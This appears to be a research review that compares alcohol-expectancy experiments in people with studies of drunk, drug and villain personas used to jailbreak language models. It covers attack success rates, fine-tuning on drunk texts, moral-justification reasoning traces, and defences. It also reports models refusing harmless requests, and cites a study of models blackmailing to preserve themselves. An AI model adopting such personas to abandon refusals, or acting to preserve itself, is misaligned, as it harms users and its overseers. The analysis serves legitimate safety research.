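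Bègue and colleagues objected that a meta-analysis cannot be better than the experiments in it. If people in the placebo group doubt that they have drunk alcohol, the experiment will underestimate the effect of believing that they have. Combining many such experiments makes the estimate more precise without correcting the bias. They also cited work by Bartholow and Heinz, who found that people recognised words related to aggression faster after seeing words or images related to alcohol, which suggested that ideas about alcohol can have effects separate from those of drinking it.

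Their own experiment, the food-tasting study that crossed three actual doses of alcohol with three expected ones, used 116 men from the Grenoble area. The largest dose the researchers led any of them to expect was five or six glasses of vodka.

An actor posing as another taster was rude to each man at the start. Later the actor seasoned a plate of mashed potato for him, kicked his chair, promised that the mash would blow his head off, and slammed the door. The man had to eat the mash or lose part of his pay. A second actor, who seemed to have watched the whole quarrel, then told him to take revenge. The man was left alone behind a screen to season the first actor's plate, with 50 doses of Tabasco and 80 doses of salt within reach, and the researchers counted the doses he used.

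The more alcohol men thought they had drunk, the more hot sauce and salt they used. After the researchers converted the doses to logarithms to reduce the influence of extreme values, the coefficient was 0.13 (p < .05) for expected dose and 0.01 (p < .94) for actual dose. The coefficients are in different units, so their sizes can't be compared directly, but only expected dose predicted aggression. There was no sign that the effect of belief depended on how much a man had actually drunk.

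This is the best evidence that belief alone can make people more aggressive, but it is one experiment, with a result close to the usual threshold for significance (t = 1.99). Removing two outliers made the effect of belief a little stronger. The researchers had expected alcohol to have an effect too, and offered three possible reasons why they didn't find one. Some men might have been past their peak blood alcohol level, but this can't have been true of many, because the test came on average 37 minutes after the drinks and the peak usually comes after 45 to 60 minutes. Hot sauce might be a less sensitive measure of drunken aggression than electric shocks. And the provocation was so strong that sober men might have retaliated as much as drunk ones.

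The third explanation is the most serious, because it follows from the theories of impairment. Steele and Southwick expected alcohol to matter when a person has strong reasons both to act and to hold back. These men may have had little reason to hold back, since they had been insulted, a bystander was egging them on and nobody else was watching.

The men knew they were doing something wrong. When a supposed manager later asked how much Tabasco they had used, they admitted to an average of 3.7 doses, but the true average was 5.9. Poor memory could explain some of the gap, but the men also under-reported their use of salt. Believing they were drunk apparently made them more willing to retaliate without convincing them that retaliation was acceptable.

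Quigley and Leonard combine the two kinds of theory. They concluded that believing alcohol causes aggression does make drunk people more aggressive, but only where the setting encourages aggression. They thought the drug contributed to this effect by drawing attention to provocative cues. The hot sauce experiment had such a setting, but belief had a similar effect at every dose, which did not support the role they gave to the drug.

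### Behaviours that follow the belief

Hull and Bond's 1986 meta-analysis used only balanced placebo experiments, from 34 articles. Its main finding, as Assefi and Garry summarise it in *ABSOLUT® Memory Distortions* (2003), was that believing one has drunk alcohol changes social behaviour but not reaction times, memory for word lists or general knowledge. The affected behaviours are mostly ones people normally restrain, including harmless ones such as bursts of laughter.

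Aggression fits this division badly. It is a social behaviour that people keep in check, but Hull and Bond found that alcohol increased it and the belief that one had drunk alcohol did not. They had only five articles on aggression, with the problems of participant suspicion that Bègue and colleagues later criticised. Sexual behaviour fits better. Assefi and Garry cite experiments in which a placebo increased sexual arousal and interest in erotic material, and the review *Alcohol and Sexual Assault* notes that researchers reached a different conclusion about aggression, which they attributed mainly to the drug.

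Assefi and Garry wanted to know whether believing they had drunk alcohol could affect people's memory if the test had a social side. They gave students plain tonic in a room set up as a bar and told half of them it was vodka and tonic. The students watched slides of a man shoplifting, then read an account of the theft that contained false details about four of eight objects. Finally, they chose between the true and false details.

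Students who thought they had drunk vodka accepted more of the false details. They did no worse on objects that the account had described neutrally, so their memory of the slides was intact. They were also more confident in their answers, whether right or wrong. Assefi and Garry concluded that the fake alcohol had made people more willing to go along with a suggestion. The evidence is modest because the key result had a p-value of .04 among 117 students, and each group in the bar shared one drink condition, so students in a group were not fully independent. But the pattern is informative, because a general loss of memory would have lowered both scores.

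Hull and Bond's summary implies a sharper line between social and nonsocial behaviour than there is. Christiansen, Jennings and Rose gave 32 drinkers a placebo on one occasion and an ordinary drink on another, then tested them on a task that required responding to some signals and holding back on others. The placebo made them worse at holding back. A poor score on a test of self-control therefore doesn't prove that a drug has damaged self-control.

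Alcohol can also impair control. *Moderate acute alcohol use impairs intentional inhibition rather than stimulus-driven inhibition* compared stopping by one's own decision with stopping at a signal, and found that a moderate dose impaired the first. Stopping by one's own decision may be closer to everyday rule-keeping, where there is usually no signal.

For risky choices, the answer depends on dose. *Pharmacological and Expectancy Effects of a Low Amount of Alcohol Drinking* found that students' belief that they were drinking alcohol changed their choices more than the alcohol did. However, the intended blood alcohol level was only 0.02%, and the researchers did not measure the actual level during the experiment. At such a low dose, alcohol was unlikely to affect choices as much as the belief did.

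*Alcohol and morality* comes closest to addressing rule-breaking directly. It reports that one drink made people more willing to say they would harm others or behave impurely, but questionnaire answers are weak evidence of what people would actually do. About two thirds of the placebo group later identified their drink correctly, so a comparison with that group may not hold constant what people believed they were drinking.

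### Women, and aggression towards women

Most of the evidence on aggression comes from men. Crane, Licata and colleagues (2017), in *The proximal effects of acute alcohol use on female aggression*, pooled 12 results from 11 articles and found that alcohol made women slightly more aggressive, by 0.17 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.30). Two earlier meta-analyses had found no significant effect in women, but according to the review *Aggression in Women* they had too little data to detect one. *The Proximal Effects of Acute Alcohol Consumption on Male-to-Female Aggression* (2015) put the effect of alcohol on men's aggression towards women at 0.36 standard deviations.

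Crane and colleagues combined experiments that compared alcohol with a placebo, which hold belief constant, and experiments that compared it with no alcohol, which don't. Their figure therefore doesn't show how much of women's aggression comes from the drug.

The sex of the target may matter more for the dispute about excuses. In a small set of studies that Bushman and Cooper analysed separately, anti-placebo subjects were 0.51 standard deviations more aggressive than controls towards a woman and 0.30 less aggressive towards a man. Bushman and Cooper suggested that alcohol either lowers inhibitions about attacking women or gives people an excuse for it. Anti-placebo subjects think they drank tonic, so they have no such excuse, and the result favours an effect of the drug itself unless they had guessed that they were drinking alcohol. The result rests on seven effect sizes, and the confidence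 interval for female targets almost reaches zero.

### What carries over to a language model

In people, the effect of believing they are drunk depends on the behavior being measured. The belief alone seems to be enough to make them more suggestible, but the evidence on aggression is divided, and memory for word lists hardly changes. People designing jailbreak evaluations should expect the effects of a drunk persona to vary too. A persona that makes a model more willing to write insults may not make it more willing to help with fraud, and averaging over both kinds of request would hide the difference.

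The hot sauce and shoplifting experiments also show that learned ideas about alcohol can change how unimpaired people behave. A model has learned many of the same ideas from human writing, so a higher attack success rate under a drunk persona is not by itself evidence of impairment.

Alcohol myopia complicates the test in which one added sentence withdraws the drunk character's permission to answer harmful requests. A clear norm restrained Jeavons and Taylor's subjects even though they were actually drunk. A model with a weakened link between harm and refusal might likewise start refusing again when the prompt makes the rule prominent, so the test needs a comparison with a deliberately impaired model.

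## What happens when a language model is told it is drunk?

Shetty and colleagues, who found that a drunk persona makes several models more compliant, also produced drunken writing in two other ways. They fine-tuned models on messages by drunk people, which changed the models' weights. They then applied reinforcement learning to some of these models, rewarding text that a classifier rated as more drunk. They tested each version on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set covering ten kinds of misuse, and had a large Llama model judge the replies. The table gives the attack success rates.

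| Model | Drunk persona in the prompt | Fine-tuned on drunk texts | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 31% | 51% | 41% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 76% | 63% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B | 90% | 74% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 | 45% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 21% | 41% | – |

OpenAI's safety checks blocked the fine-tuning of GPT-3.5, and the reinforcement learning needed weights that OpenAI does not release. All five models date from 2023 or 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to how a drunk persona affects current models.

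### Compliance without the persona

The table doesn't include results for the same models with no persona, but other researchers have measured something close to this for LLaMA2. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent it 50 harmful requests in their original wording, and none succeeded. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), it replied safely to 99.8% of plain requests. Although both teams used an older test set that supplied only 18 of JailbreakBench's 100 requests, LLaMA2's baseline is probably near zero. If so, most of its 31% is due to the persona.

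Mistral's 90% is harder to interpret, because some small models often give unsafe replies to plain requests. DeepSeek-7B-Chat, for example, did so about 45% of the time in the second of those studies. If Mistral's baseline were that high, the persona would account for only about half of its 90%.

Even LLaMA2's refusals are a matter of probability. Nguyen and colleagues sent it each of their 50 requests 100 times, with no jailbreak, and their main evaluator (another language model) found a harmful answer to half of them. If every request had the same chance p of succeeding on each try, then:

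1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.5, so p ≈ 0.7%

This figure is rough because real requests differ in difficulty, but it suggests that the drunk persona may raise a small chance of compliance that is always present.

LLaMA2 also refuses many things it shouldn't. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, and LLaMA2 refused more than 60% of the harmless ones. A persona that made it less cautious about sensitive topics could therefore raise the attack success rate without changing how it responds to harm itself. Researchers could check this by also testing the persona on the harmless requests. If the refusal rate dropped equally for both sets, the persona would have reduced general caution.

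Shetty and colleagues compare their methods with earlier attacks, and on most models only one of those attacks did better. However, their figures for the earlier attacks match those published by Chao and colleagues, whose judge had different instructions. Shetty and colleagues told their own judge to be lenient and to accept any reply that showed willingness and gave seemingly related information. The comparison may therefore overstate how well the drunk persona works relative to the earlier attacks. Their judge agreed with human annotators reasonably well, with a kappa of 0.65 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), while the two annotators reached 0.82 with each other.

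### Sober personas as controls

A drunk character is uninhibited and also spells badly. Shetty and colleagues tested these traits separately, using one sober persona that was uninhibited and another that made typos.

| Model | Drunk | Sober but uninhibited | Typos only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 45% | 35% | 26% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 31% | 17% | 44% |

With 100 requests per condition, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two of these rates is about 13 points. Every persona received the same requests, so comparing the results request by request would be more precise, but the published totals aren't enough to do that.

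On GPT-3.5, the sober uninhibited persona did almost as well as the drunk one, and the 10-point gap is within the margin of error. This favours the script account, since an uninhibited character can produce most of the effect without any suggestion of impairment, as villain personas also can. On LLaMA2, the drunk persona beat the sober one by 14 points, so drunkenness probably adds something beyond a lack of inhibition there.

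The typo persona produced the most compliance on LLaMA2, so a story about drinking is not necessary to make this model comply. Degradation might explain this, if the model learned to refuse in clean prose and refuses less reliably when it has to misspell. A script could also explain it, because people who type carelessly tend to be informal and unguarded. The judge might also be worse at recognising a refusal full of typos.

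One defence that Shetty and colleagues tested, SmoothLLM, makes several slightly garbled copies of a prompt and takes a majority verdict on the replies. It cut the drunk persona's success rate on GPT-3.5 from 45% to 12%, but raised it on LLaMA2 from 31% to 90%. Garbled text seems to weaken LLaMA2's refusals whether or not the text relates to drunkenness. The rise could also come from incoherent replies that the judge accepted. Shetty and colleagues argue that an incoherent answer is still dangerous because an attacker can ask a model to tidy it up. That is a reasonable view of the risk, but counting such answers as successes makes the success rate less useful for finding out why refusal failed.

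### Why fine-tuning is not a drink

Because of their training data, the fine-tuned models don't belong in the anti-placebo cell, where people get alcohol without being told, even though the harmful requests they received didn't mention drunkenness.

Shetty and colleagues collected messages from a website of embarrassing late-night texts and a Reddit forum for drunk people. They trained a classifier on about 250 texts whose writers had said they were drunk, and used it to select posts from the forum. They then had GPT-4o write a short request that each message could answer. The models thus learned to answer requests as a drunk person would, often from examples that mention being drunk. This is like having sober people study thousands of drunk messages and practise writing more, which would not make them intoxicated.

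Fine-tuning also changes the weights, which could weaken refusal whatever the texts are about. To help narrow down the cause, Shetty and colleagues ran two controls. They fine-tuned the three open models on texts with typos but no drunk language, and separately on drunk texts with the toxic ones removed.

| Model | All drunk texts | Typos, not drunk | Drunk, toxic texts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
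| LLaMA2-7B | 51% | 40% | 58% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 63% | 50% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 85% | 81% |

Removing the toxic texts made little difference. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the models became harmful by copying harmful examples. The typo-only texts did slightly worse than drunk texts on two models and better on the third, with an average gap of 4 points. The drunken content therefore added little to the effect of the rest of the training. Testing whether the typos themselves mattered would have required another control, with the same amount of training on correctly spelled, sober messages.

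The reinforcement-learning results also make it unlikely that drunkenness itself causes the safety failures. In all three open models, the classifier rated the reinforcement-learning version's text as more drunk than the fine-tuned version's, but the reinforcement-learning version complied less often. On LLaMA3, the average drunkenness score rose from 0.78 to 0.90 while attack success fell from 63% to 35%. But these results may be unstable. When the researchers removed toxic texts from the data, attack success on LLaMA3 under reinforcement learning rose to 63%, and the change in content is hard to accept as the explanation.

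Other work shows that training a model on a narrow skill can easily teach it a character too. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on unsafe medical advice, and the models began giving unsafe advice about home repairs as well. After a standard statistical transformation, the unsafe rate in medicine predicted the rate in home repairs with an R² of 0.97 across models and training settings. They studied unsafe advisers and flatterers, not drunks, but a model trained on drunk texts could plausibly acquire a general drunk character in the same way. Training would then both change the weights and teach the script, and the success rate could not be used to separate their effects.

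Shetty and colleagues describe their subject as drunk language, meaning text written under the influence of alcohol, and do not claim to model intoxication itself. For future work, they suggest finding a "drunk" direction in a model's activations and steering along it. Steering would avoid retraining, but a direction extracted from drunk text would still encode the meaning of drunkenness, so it would have the same problem as fine-tuning.

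### Keeping secrets

The second benchmark, ConfAIde, tests whether a model understands when private information should stay private. On this benchmark, Shetty and colleagues did test the unmodified models. In one task, the model reads a story and has to list the characters who know a secret. GPT-4's error rate on this task rose from 7% to 80% with the drunk persona.

Other results were less consistent. GPT-4's free replies leaked private information in every scenario before it had a persona and in 97% afterwards. LLaMA2 already failed nearly every question in the hardest part of the benchmark without a persona, so adding one could not raise its failure rate much.

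The jump from 7% to 80% looks like lost ability, because losing track of who knows a secret is different from choosing to reveal it. But the model might also list the wrong people because it is playing a drunk, or ramble and never produce a usable list. One published reply to another ConfAIde question is mostly hiccups. The jump could therefore reflect how the model answered more than what it was able to work out.

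### Drugs and science questions

This problem is easier to see in an experiment with no harmful requests. In *LLMs on Drugs*, Doudkin (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini 100 multiple-choice science questions under each of five conditions (sober, or on alcohol, cannabis, cocaine or LSD). A single sentence set up each condition, and nothing else about the model changed. A separate instruction told the model to end with the letter of its answer. If the grading program found no letter, it marked the answer wrong.

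Accuracy fell from 45% when sober to 10% on alcohol. However, the program could not find a letter in 60 of the alcohol replies, compared with 21 of the sober ones. The last column below excludes those replies.

| Condition | Correct out of 100 | No letter found | Correct among replies with a letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | 45 | 21 | 45 of 79 (57%) |
| Cannabis | 30 | 38 | 30 of 62 (48%) |
| Cocaine | 21 | 55 | 21 of 45 (47%) |
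| LSD | 19 | 53 | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| Alcohol | 10 | 60 | 10 of 40 (25%) |

In the last column, the differences between the sober condition and the cannabis, cocaine and LSD conditions are small enough to be due to chance. Alcohol still looks damaging, at 25% compared with 57% for the sober condition.

The last column can also mislead, because the replies with a letter are not a random sample. Doudkin noticed that the model often began to reason correctly and then never gave a letter. If it left out the letter mainly on questions it was getting right, the remaining replies would make it look less able than it was. Depending on whether all the missing answers were wrong or all were right, the model could answer between 45 and 66 questions when sober, and between 10 and 70 on alcohol. These ranges overlap, so the data don't prove that the drunk persona reduced the model's knowledge of science.

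Missing letters could explain the whole effect only by a strong coincidence, though. Suppose the sober model could answer 57 of the 100 questions. To match it, the drunk model must have been right on 47 of the 60 questions where it gave no letter (78%), but on only 10 of the other 40 (25%). Some real loss of accuracy seems more likely, unless the grading went wrong in another way.

The grading program may have produced the low score on alcohol. If a reply had no explicit answer line, the program took the first option letter it could find, which could be a stray capital A in a rambling reply. Most of these questions have four options, so letters picked up by accident would be right about a quarter of the time, which is the score on alcohol. Doudkin published the replies, so readers can check whether this happened.

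The sober score of 45% is also suspiciously low, since much older models had scored above 90% on this benchmark. The limit of 300 tokens per reply may be the cause. GPT-5-mini produces hidden reasoning before its visible answer, and OpenAI counts that reasoning towards the limit. Even under cannabis, the wordiest condition, the median reply had only 268 characters, far below 300 tokens. If hidden reasoning used up most of the limit, a persona that led to longer hidden reasoning would cut more replies short, which would look like incompetence.

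### Lost formatting can pass for lost ability

An automatic grader's score depends on two things:

score = (share of replies with a letter) × (accuracy among those replies)

For the sober condition this is 0.79 × 0.57 = 0.45, and for alcohol it is 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10. A model as accurate as the sober one that left out letters as often as the drunk one would score 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.23. By this calculation, missing letters account for 22 of the 35 points lost. But if the accuracy changes first, missing letters account for only 10 points. There is no single correct share, because each missing letter lowers the score more when the model's answers are more accurate. For cocaine, missing letters alone would lower the score to about 26, close to the 21 that Doudkin found.

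Doudkin attributes the drops in accuracy largely to the model's failure to keep to the answer format. That failure still matters to anyone whose software needs a letter. The script account can explain it simply, because the alcohol sentence encouraged a loose, conversational manner and a drunk person is unlikely to follow instructions about punctuation. But the drops are weak evidence that a persona damages reasoning. A better test would let the model finish its reply, have a person or a second model identify the intended answer in each reply, and report formatting separately.

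Doudkin's program treats a reply it can't parse as a failure. The crudest way of scoring jailbreaks makes the opposite mistake by treating any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a harmful request into a less common language and translate the reply back. Keyword matching counted 144 of 150 attempts as successful, but an evaluator that assessed the replies' content counted only 4. When the researchers looked at 50 replies from one model, they found that 31 had translated the request instead of answering it.

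Keyword matching can miss a drunk persona's refusals, because a slurred refusal may not contain any of the expected phrases. Shetty and colleagues instead used a judge that read the replies, and they told it not to count unrelated text. Mukherjee and colleagues put incoherent or badly repetitive replies in a separate category, and discarded any test in which these made up 25% or more of the replies. A jailbreak evaluation with the same category could show how much of a persona's effect is useful help and how much is nonsense.

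### Which cells these experiments fill

Doudkin's sober condition corresponds to the control cell of the balanced placebo design, and his alcohol condition to the placebo cell. The difference in results between them is the effect of telling the model it is drunk, if an instruction to act drunk works like a belief about being drunk. The drunk prompts that Shetty and colleagues used also belong in the placebo cell, but their jailbreak tests have no matching control.

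Both studies therefore cover only the no-drug conditions of the design. Neither includes a model whose refusals the experimenters impaired without also teaching it about drunkenness. The fine-tuned models don't qualify because the training that changed their weights also taught them the script. The anti-placebo condition is still untested, and so is the condition in which a model is both impaired and told it is drunk.

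## Does the role give the model a licence to break rules?

A drunk persona can show that a role weakens refusal, but if roles work through learned scripts, a virtuous role should also strengthen refusal. In *Knowing-but-Doing*, Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of role using 80 fictional characters, 20 at each of four moral levels: moral paragons such as Superman, flawed but good characters such as Sherlock Holmes, egoists such as Jack Sparrow, and villains such as Voldemort. They matched each character with five harmful requests that suited it and ran the resulting 400 cases on eight models from 2024 and 2025.

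Each model received the request alone, the request with a character added, and a version that turned the request into a scene from the character's life. The table gives the attack success rates for the first two versions, as scored by a judge model and rounded to whole percentages.

| Model | No persona | Paragon | Flawed but good | Egoist | Villain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 32% | 22% | 41% | 83% | 88% |
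| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 46% | 14% | 21% | 70% | 75% |
| Qwen3-32b | 58% | 40% | 40% | 77% | 90% |
| Qwen3-8b | 49% | 35% | 34% | 68% | 72% |
| Doubao-1.5-pro-Character | 62% | 36% | 40% | 66% | 76% |
| LLaMA3.1-70b | 56% | 19% | 23% | 60% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11% | 1% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| CoSER-8B | 4% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 3% |

On Qwen3-32b, an open model from Alibaba, adding a paragon lowered the rate by 18 points and adding a villain raised it by 32. On DeepSeek-v3.2, a paragon lowered it by 32 points and a villain raised it by 29. The rate rises unevenly as the characters get worse. It jumps by 37 points on Qwen3-32b and 49 on DeepSeek-v3.2 between flawed but good characters and egoists, who would break a rule for personal gain, then rises much less between egoists and villains.

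### Why a two-way effect counts against general damage

If playing a role weakened refusal in general, every character should make refusal rarer, but the paragon made it more common. The requests used persuasion techniques that got Qwen3-32b to answer 58% of them with no persona, so refusal had room to increase.

A supporter of the degradation account could reply that some roles strengthen the refusal process while others weaken it, but that would make the effect depend on what the role means, which is most of what the script account claims. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports a similar symmetry for directions in activation space. For four pairs of opposed traits, such as evil and nurturing, the directions extracted for the two traits had roughly mirror-image effects on behaviour, which general damage would not produce.

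The script account fits some of the eight models badly. The paragon lowered attack success on all eight, but the villain raised it on only five. GPT-OSS-20B and CoSER-8B complied less often when given any kind of character than when given none, although they complied so rarely that the differences are small. LLaMA3.1-70b answered 60% of requests as an egoist but only 36% as a villain, which is fewer than it answered with no persona. The script account predicts that a villain would comply at least as often as an egoist. Perhaps the description of a cruel character also made the malice in the request easier to detect and so led to more refusals.

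The villains might also have received easier requests, since each character had its own. Qin and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32b by swapping requests between paragons and villains. With no persona, both sets succeeded 60% of the time. When playing paragons, the model answered 27% of the paragons' requests and 18% of the villains'. When playing villains, it answered 59% of either set. The choice of requests therefore doesn't explain the gap between the characters.

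However, the 59% rate in the swap is no higher than the rate with no persona, and far below the 86% to 90% that villains reached on the same model in the main experiment. Qin and colleagues treat the swap as a separate check and don't explain the difference. On its own, the swap supports the claim that paragons protect a model, but not the claim that villains endanger it.

Turning the request into a scene raised the villain results by only 9 points on DeepSeek-v3.2 and lowered them by only 4 on Qwen3-32b, but it raised them from 3% to 40% on CoSER-8B, a model optimised for role-play. Chowdhury and colleagues found that the scenario and the response instructions produced most of the effect, and that adding a persona to both raised harmful compliance by an average of 12.4 points. Their role-play prompts used settings such as threat analysis and historical research. Those roles call for less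 wrongdoing than Voldemort's does, which may be why the persona mattered less.

One result fits the degradation account better. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that, early in a conversation, models with personas answered more harmful requests than models without them, but also refused more harmless ones. A permissive script should reduce refusals of both, so this pattern looks more like a reduced ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. However, as the conversations went on, the models increasingly refused harmless questions about public or fictional people, which a character might have its own reasons to decline.

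### Moral disengagement

Qin and colleagues explain the villain results with moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of how people do harm without thinking badly of themselves. People normally hold themselves to their own moral standards, and Bandura described eight ways they avoid doing so. They may tell themselves that the harm serves a worthy cause, give it a harmless name, or compare it with something worse. They may pass responsibility to a superior, spread it across a group, or play down the consequences. They may see the victims as less than human, or blame them. People can use drinking as an excuse in much the same way.

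Four of the eight models write out their reasoning before they answer. Qin and colleagues had a judge model, GPT-4o mini, search this reasoning for Bandura's eight mechanisms and for any recognition that the request was harmful. They call the pattern they found "knowing but doing", in which the model notes the harm, justifies it and complies, but they don't claim that the model has a conscience.

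The table gives their results for villains in the rewritten scenes.

| Model | Trace recognised the risk | Trace contained "moral justification" | Model answered the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 63.6% | 89.9% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-32b | 66.0% | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-8b | 54.1% | 93.9% | 73.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.9% | 17.2% | 4.0% |

### What the 92% figure measures

In their introduction, Qin and colleagues write that in 92% of successful villain jailbreaks, the model identified the harm in its trace and then justified it. That figure matches Qwen3-32b's moral justification rate, which covers all villain cases, whether or not the attack succeeded. The GPT-OSS-20B row confirms that the rate covers all cases, because 17.2% can't be a share of the roughly four requests in 100 that the model answered.

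The justification also can't have followed recognition of harm in 92% of Qwen3-32b's cases, because the judge found recognition in only 66%. The published totals do put limits on how often recognition, justification and compliance occurred together:

lowest possible share = 66 + 92 + 86 − 200 = 44% of all cases

highest possible share = 66% of all cases

On Qwen3-32b, 86% of the attacks succeeded, so the full pattern occurred in 51% to 77% of the successful ones. It was therefore common, though less so than one might infer from the 92%. The same calculation for Qwen3-8b gives a range of 29% to 74%.

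Of the four models, GPT-OSS-20B recognised the risk most often and almost never complied. The other three mostly complied, and the judge found no recognition in 34% to 46% of their traces. Those models may still have represented the harm internally, because Chowdhury and colleagues found that a strong internal contrast between harmful and harmless requests can survive a role-play prompt. But a trace with no sign of recognition is not evidence that the model knew the request was harmful and complied anyway.

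The judge is another source of doubt. Two of the researchers checked 200 samples and agreed with its labels for the disengagement mechanisms 97% of the time. That figure may overstate the judge's accuracy, because most of the mechanisms were rare. Qwen3-32b's traces contained an average of 1.11 of the eight, so if the 97% pools all eight labels, a judge that always answered "no" would have matched about 86% of them. A second judge model found moral justification at almost the same rate as the first (40.8% against 41.2%), so the label is at least repeatable. Qin and colleagues report no human check of the label for recognising risk, which the "knowing" half of their claim depends on.

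### Justifying harm or following instructions?

A bigger difficulty is that the judge was told to count it as moral justification when the model argued that it had to comply to stay faithful to its character. For Bandura, moral justification means presenting harm as the means to a worthy end, and staying in character as Voldemort is hardly a worthy end. A model that writes "I must stay in character" may only be following the prompt, as it would if told to answer in French.

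*HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for labelling harmful reasoning, has separate categories for adopting a persona and for settling on a charitable reading of the user's intent in order to proceed. Much of what Qin and colleagues counted as moral justification would probably fall under adopting a persona.

The traces also give little support to the idea that a role acts as a licence. The obvious excuse for a model playing a villain is that the story is fictional and nobody will be hurt, but this appeared in only 3% to 8% of traces from the three models that mostly complied. The models usually wrote that the role required the harm, and seldom that it excused it. Imitation of the character may be enough to explain why they complied.

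Following instructions and following a script are hard to separate, because a persona rarely spells out everything the character would do. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) gave models a librarian persona and then programming tasks. Anthropic's Opus wrote no code in a fifth of cases, although the persona didn't explicitly forbid it. The model had to supply the idea that librarians don't program, presumably from its training. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 effectively ignored the persona. The study interprets a persona as a soft instruction that competes with the model's default helpfulness, and it found that the outcome depends on the model.

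To measure how much the character contributes, an experimenter could keep the instruction and remove the character. Hu and Qu (2026) ran a similar test of peer pressure in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*. Earlier researchers had found that models give up correct answers when several peers endorse a wrong one. Hu and Qu repeated the wrong answer without attributing it to anyone, and six small open models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers. The figure rose to 79.4% when the wrong answer was attributed to a panel of experts, and was 10.3% when the models were just asked to check their answers. Most of the apparent conformity therefore occurred even without peers. Part of the villain effect might likewise remain if a prompt asked for ruthless advice without mentioning a villain. The experiments by Qin and colleagues have no such control.

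### Do the written reasons cause the compliance?

Qin and colleagues tested whether the traces merely rationalise a decision the model would have reached anyway. They asked a judge to predict from the trace alone whether the model would comply, and the judge was right 93.5% of the time. But a trace that ends with a decision to comply makes the reply easy to predict, even if the justification before it had no influence on that decision.

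Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, used a better test. They studied a scenario in which reasoning models blackmail someone, often after writing about their own survival. They removed a sentence from a reasoning trace, let the model continue from that point 100 times, and kept removing the idea if it came back. Removing statements about self-preservation hardly changed the models' decisions. Sentences that set out a plan had more influence. Researchers could use the same test to check whether moral justification causes role-play jailbreaks.

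A written justification may not be necessary. LLaMA3.1-70b produces no reasoning trace, but in the rewritten scenes its attack success rate was still 41 points higher for egoists than for flawed but good characters. The difference was 57 points for Qwen3-32b, which does produce a trace. Models can also rationalise without a role. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that after training on harmless reasoning tasks, models could reason their way past their safeguards without any adversarial prompt.

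### A defence that targets the justification

Qin and colleagues built a defence, MD-Shield, based on their diagnosis. They had GPT-4 rewrite cases in which a model had complied. In each rewritten trace, the character feels drawn to comply to stay consistent, considers the real harm, and rejects consistency as a reason to comply. The character then refuses without leaving the role, as a thief might turn down a job out of professional pride. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 180 such examples, with some harmless role-play mixed in.

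They compared the result with two models trained for general safety. STAR-1 was trained on about 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety policies, and RealSafe-R1 on about 15,000 examples of safe reasoning. The table gives attack success rates.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, no defence | MD-Shield | STAR-1 | RealSafe-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play, new cases | 25.8% | 8.6% | 10.9% | 5.0% |
| Role-play, new characters | 7.8% | 4.4% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
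| Persuasion attacks | 40.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks collected online | 14.2% | 4.8% | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| Role-play from SORRY-Bench | 6.6% | 2.3% | 2.7% | 5.2% |

MD-Shield works with very little data. Its clearest advantage is that the model stays in character. On SORRY-Bench, another safety test set, it scored 0.91 out of 1 for fidelity to the role, compared with 0.70 for RealSafe-R1 and 0.43 for STAR-1. But its success is weak evidence about what causes the failures. The 180 rewritten examples taught the model to refuse, and training a model on refusals should make it refuse more, whatever had made it comply. RealSafe-R1 had no training aimed at role-play justifications, yet it had a lower attack success rate than MD-Shield on four of the five tests.

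The large drop on persuasion attacks points the same way. Qin and colleagues see it as a sign that the defence generalises, but it could equally mean that the training made the model more cautious about everything. Those attacks also supplied the requests for the role-play benchmark, so the two tests aren't independent. A fairer way to test the diagnosis would be to train a second model on the same in-character refusals without the step that rejects the justification. If the second model did just as well, the justification would not matter much.

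Qin and colleagues also tried a prompt that told a smaller model, LLaMA3.1-8B, to find and refute any moral justification in its reasoning. Attack success fell only from 44.3% to 35.5%. If the role had worked purely by supplying a justification, the drop should have been larger, although the model may have followed the instruction poorly.

### Giving the model a better role

If a bad character can weaken refusal, developers might use a good one to strengthen it. Zhou and colleagues did this in the prompt, with roles such as mother and school principal. DeepSeek-V3's rate of unsafe outputs fell from 81.4% to 3.6%, but the roles alone accounted for only 22 of those 78 percentage points. The rest came from critics that sent answers back for revision, and this kind of review might help without any role.

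Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, trained the role into the model instead. They had a language model describe an honest, kind and principled character, then generated that character's answers to about 600 questions from personality and values questionnaires. They expanded the answers into varied scenes, added a small number of refusals of jailbreak prompts, and fine-tuned several models on this data. Compared with ordinary refusal training, this generally made the models more robust to unfamiliar jailbreaks and to attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer. The models also refused fewer harmless requests.

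This is better evidence for the script account than MD-Shield's success is, because most of the training material described a character rather than how to refuse. Learning how a principled person answers a values survey apparently affects how a model responds to a harmful request. But the refusals in the mixture must have contributed something, so the gain does not measure the effect of the character alone.

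### Safety-trained models make poor villains

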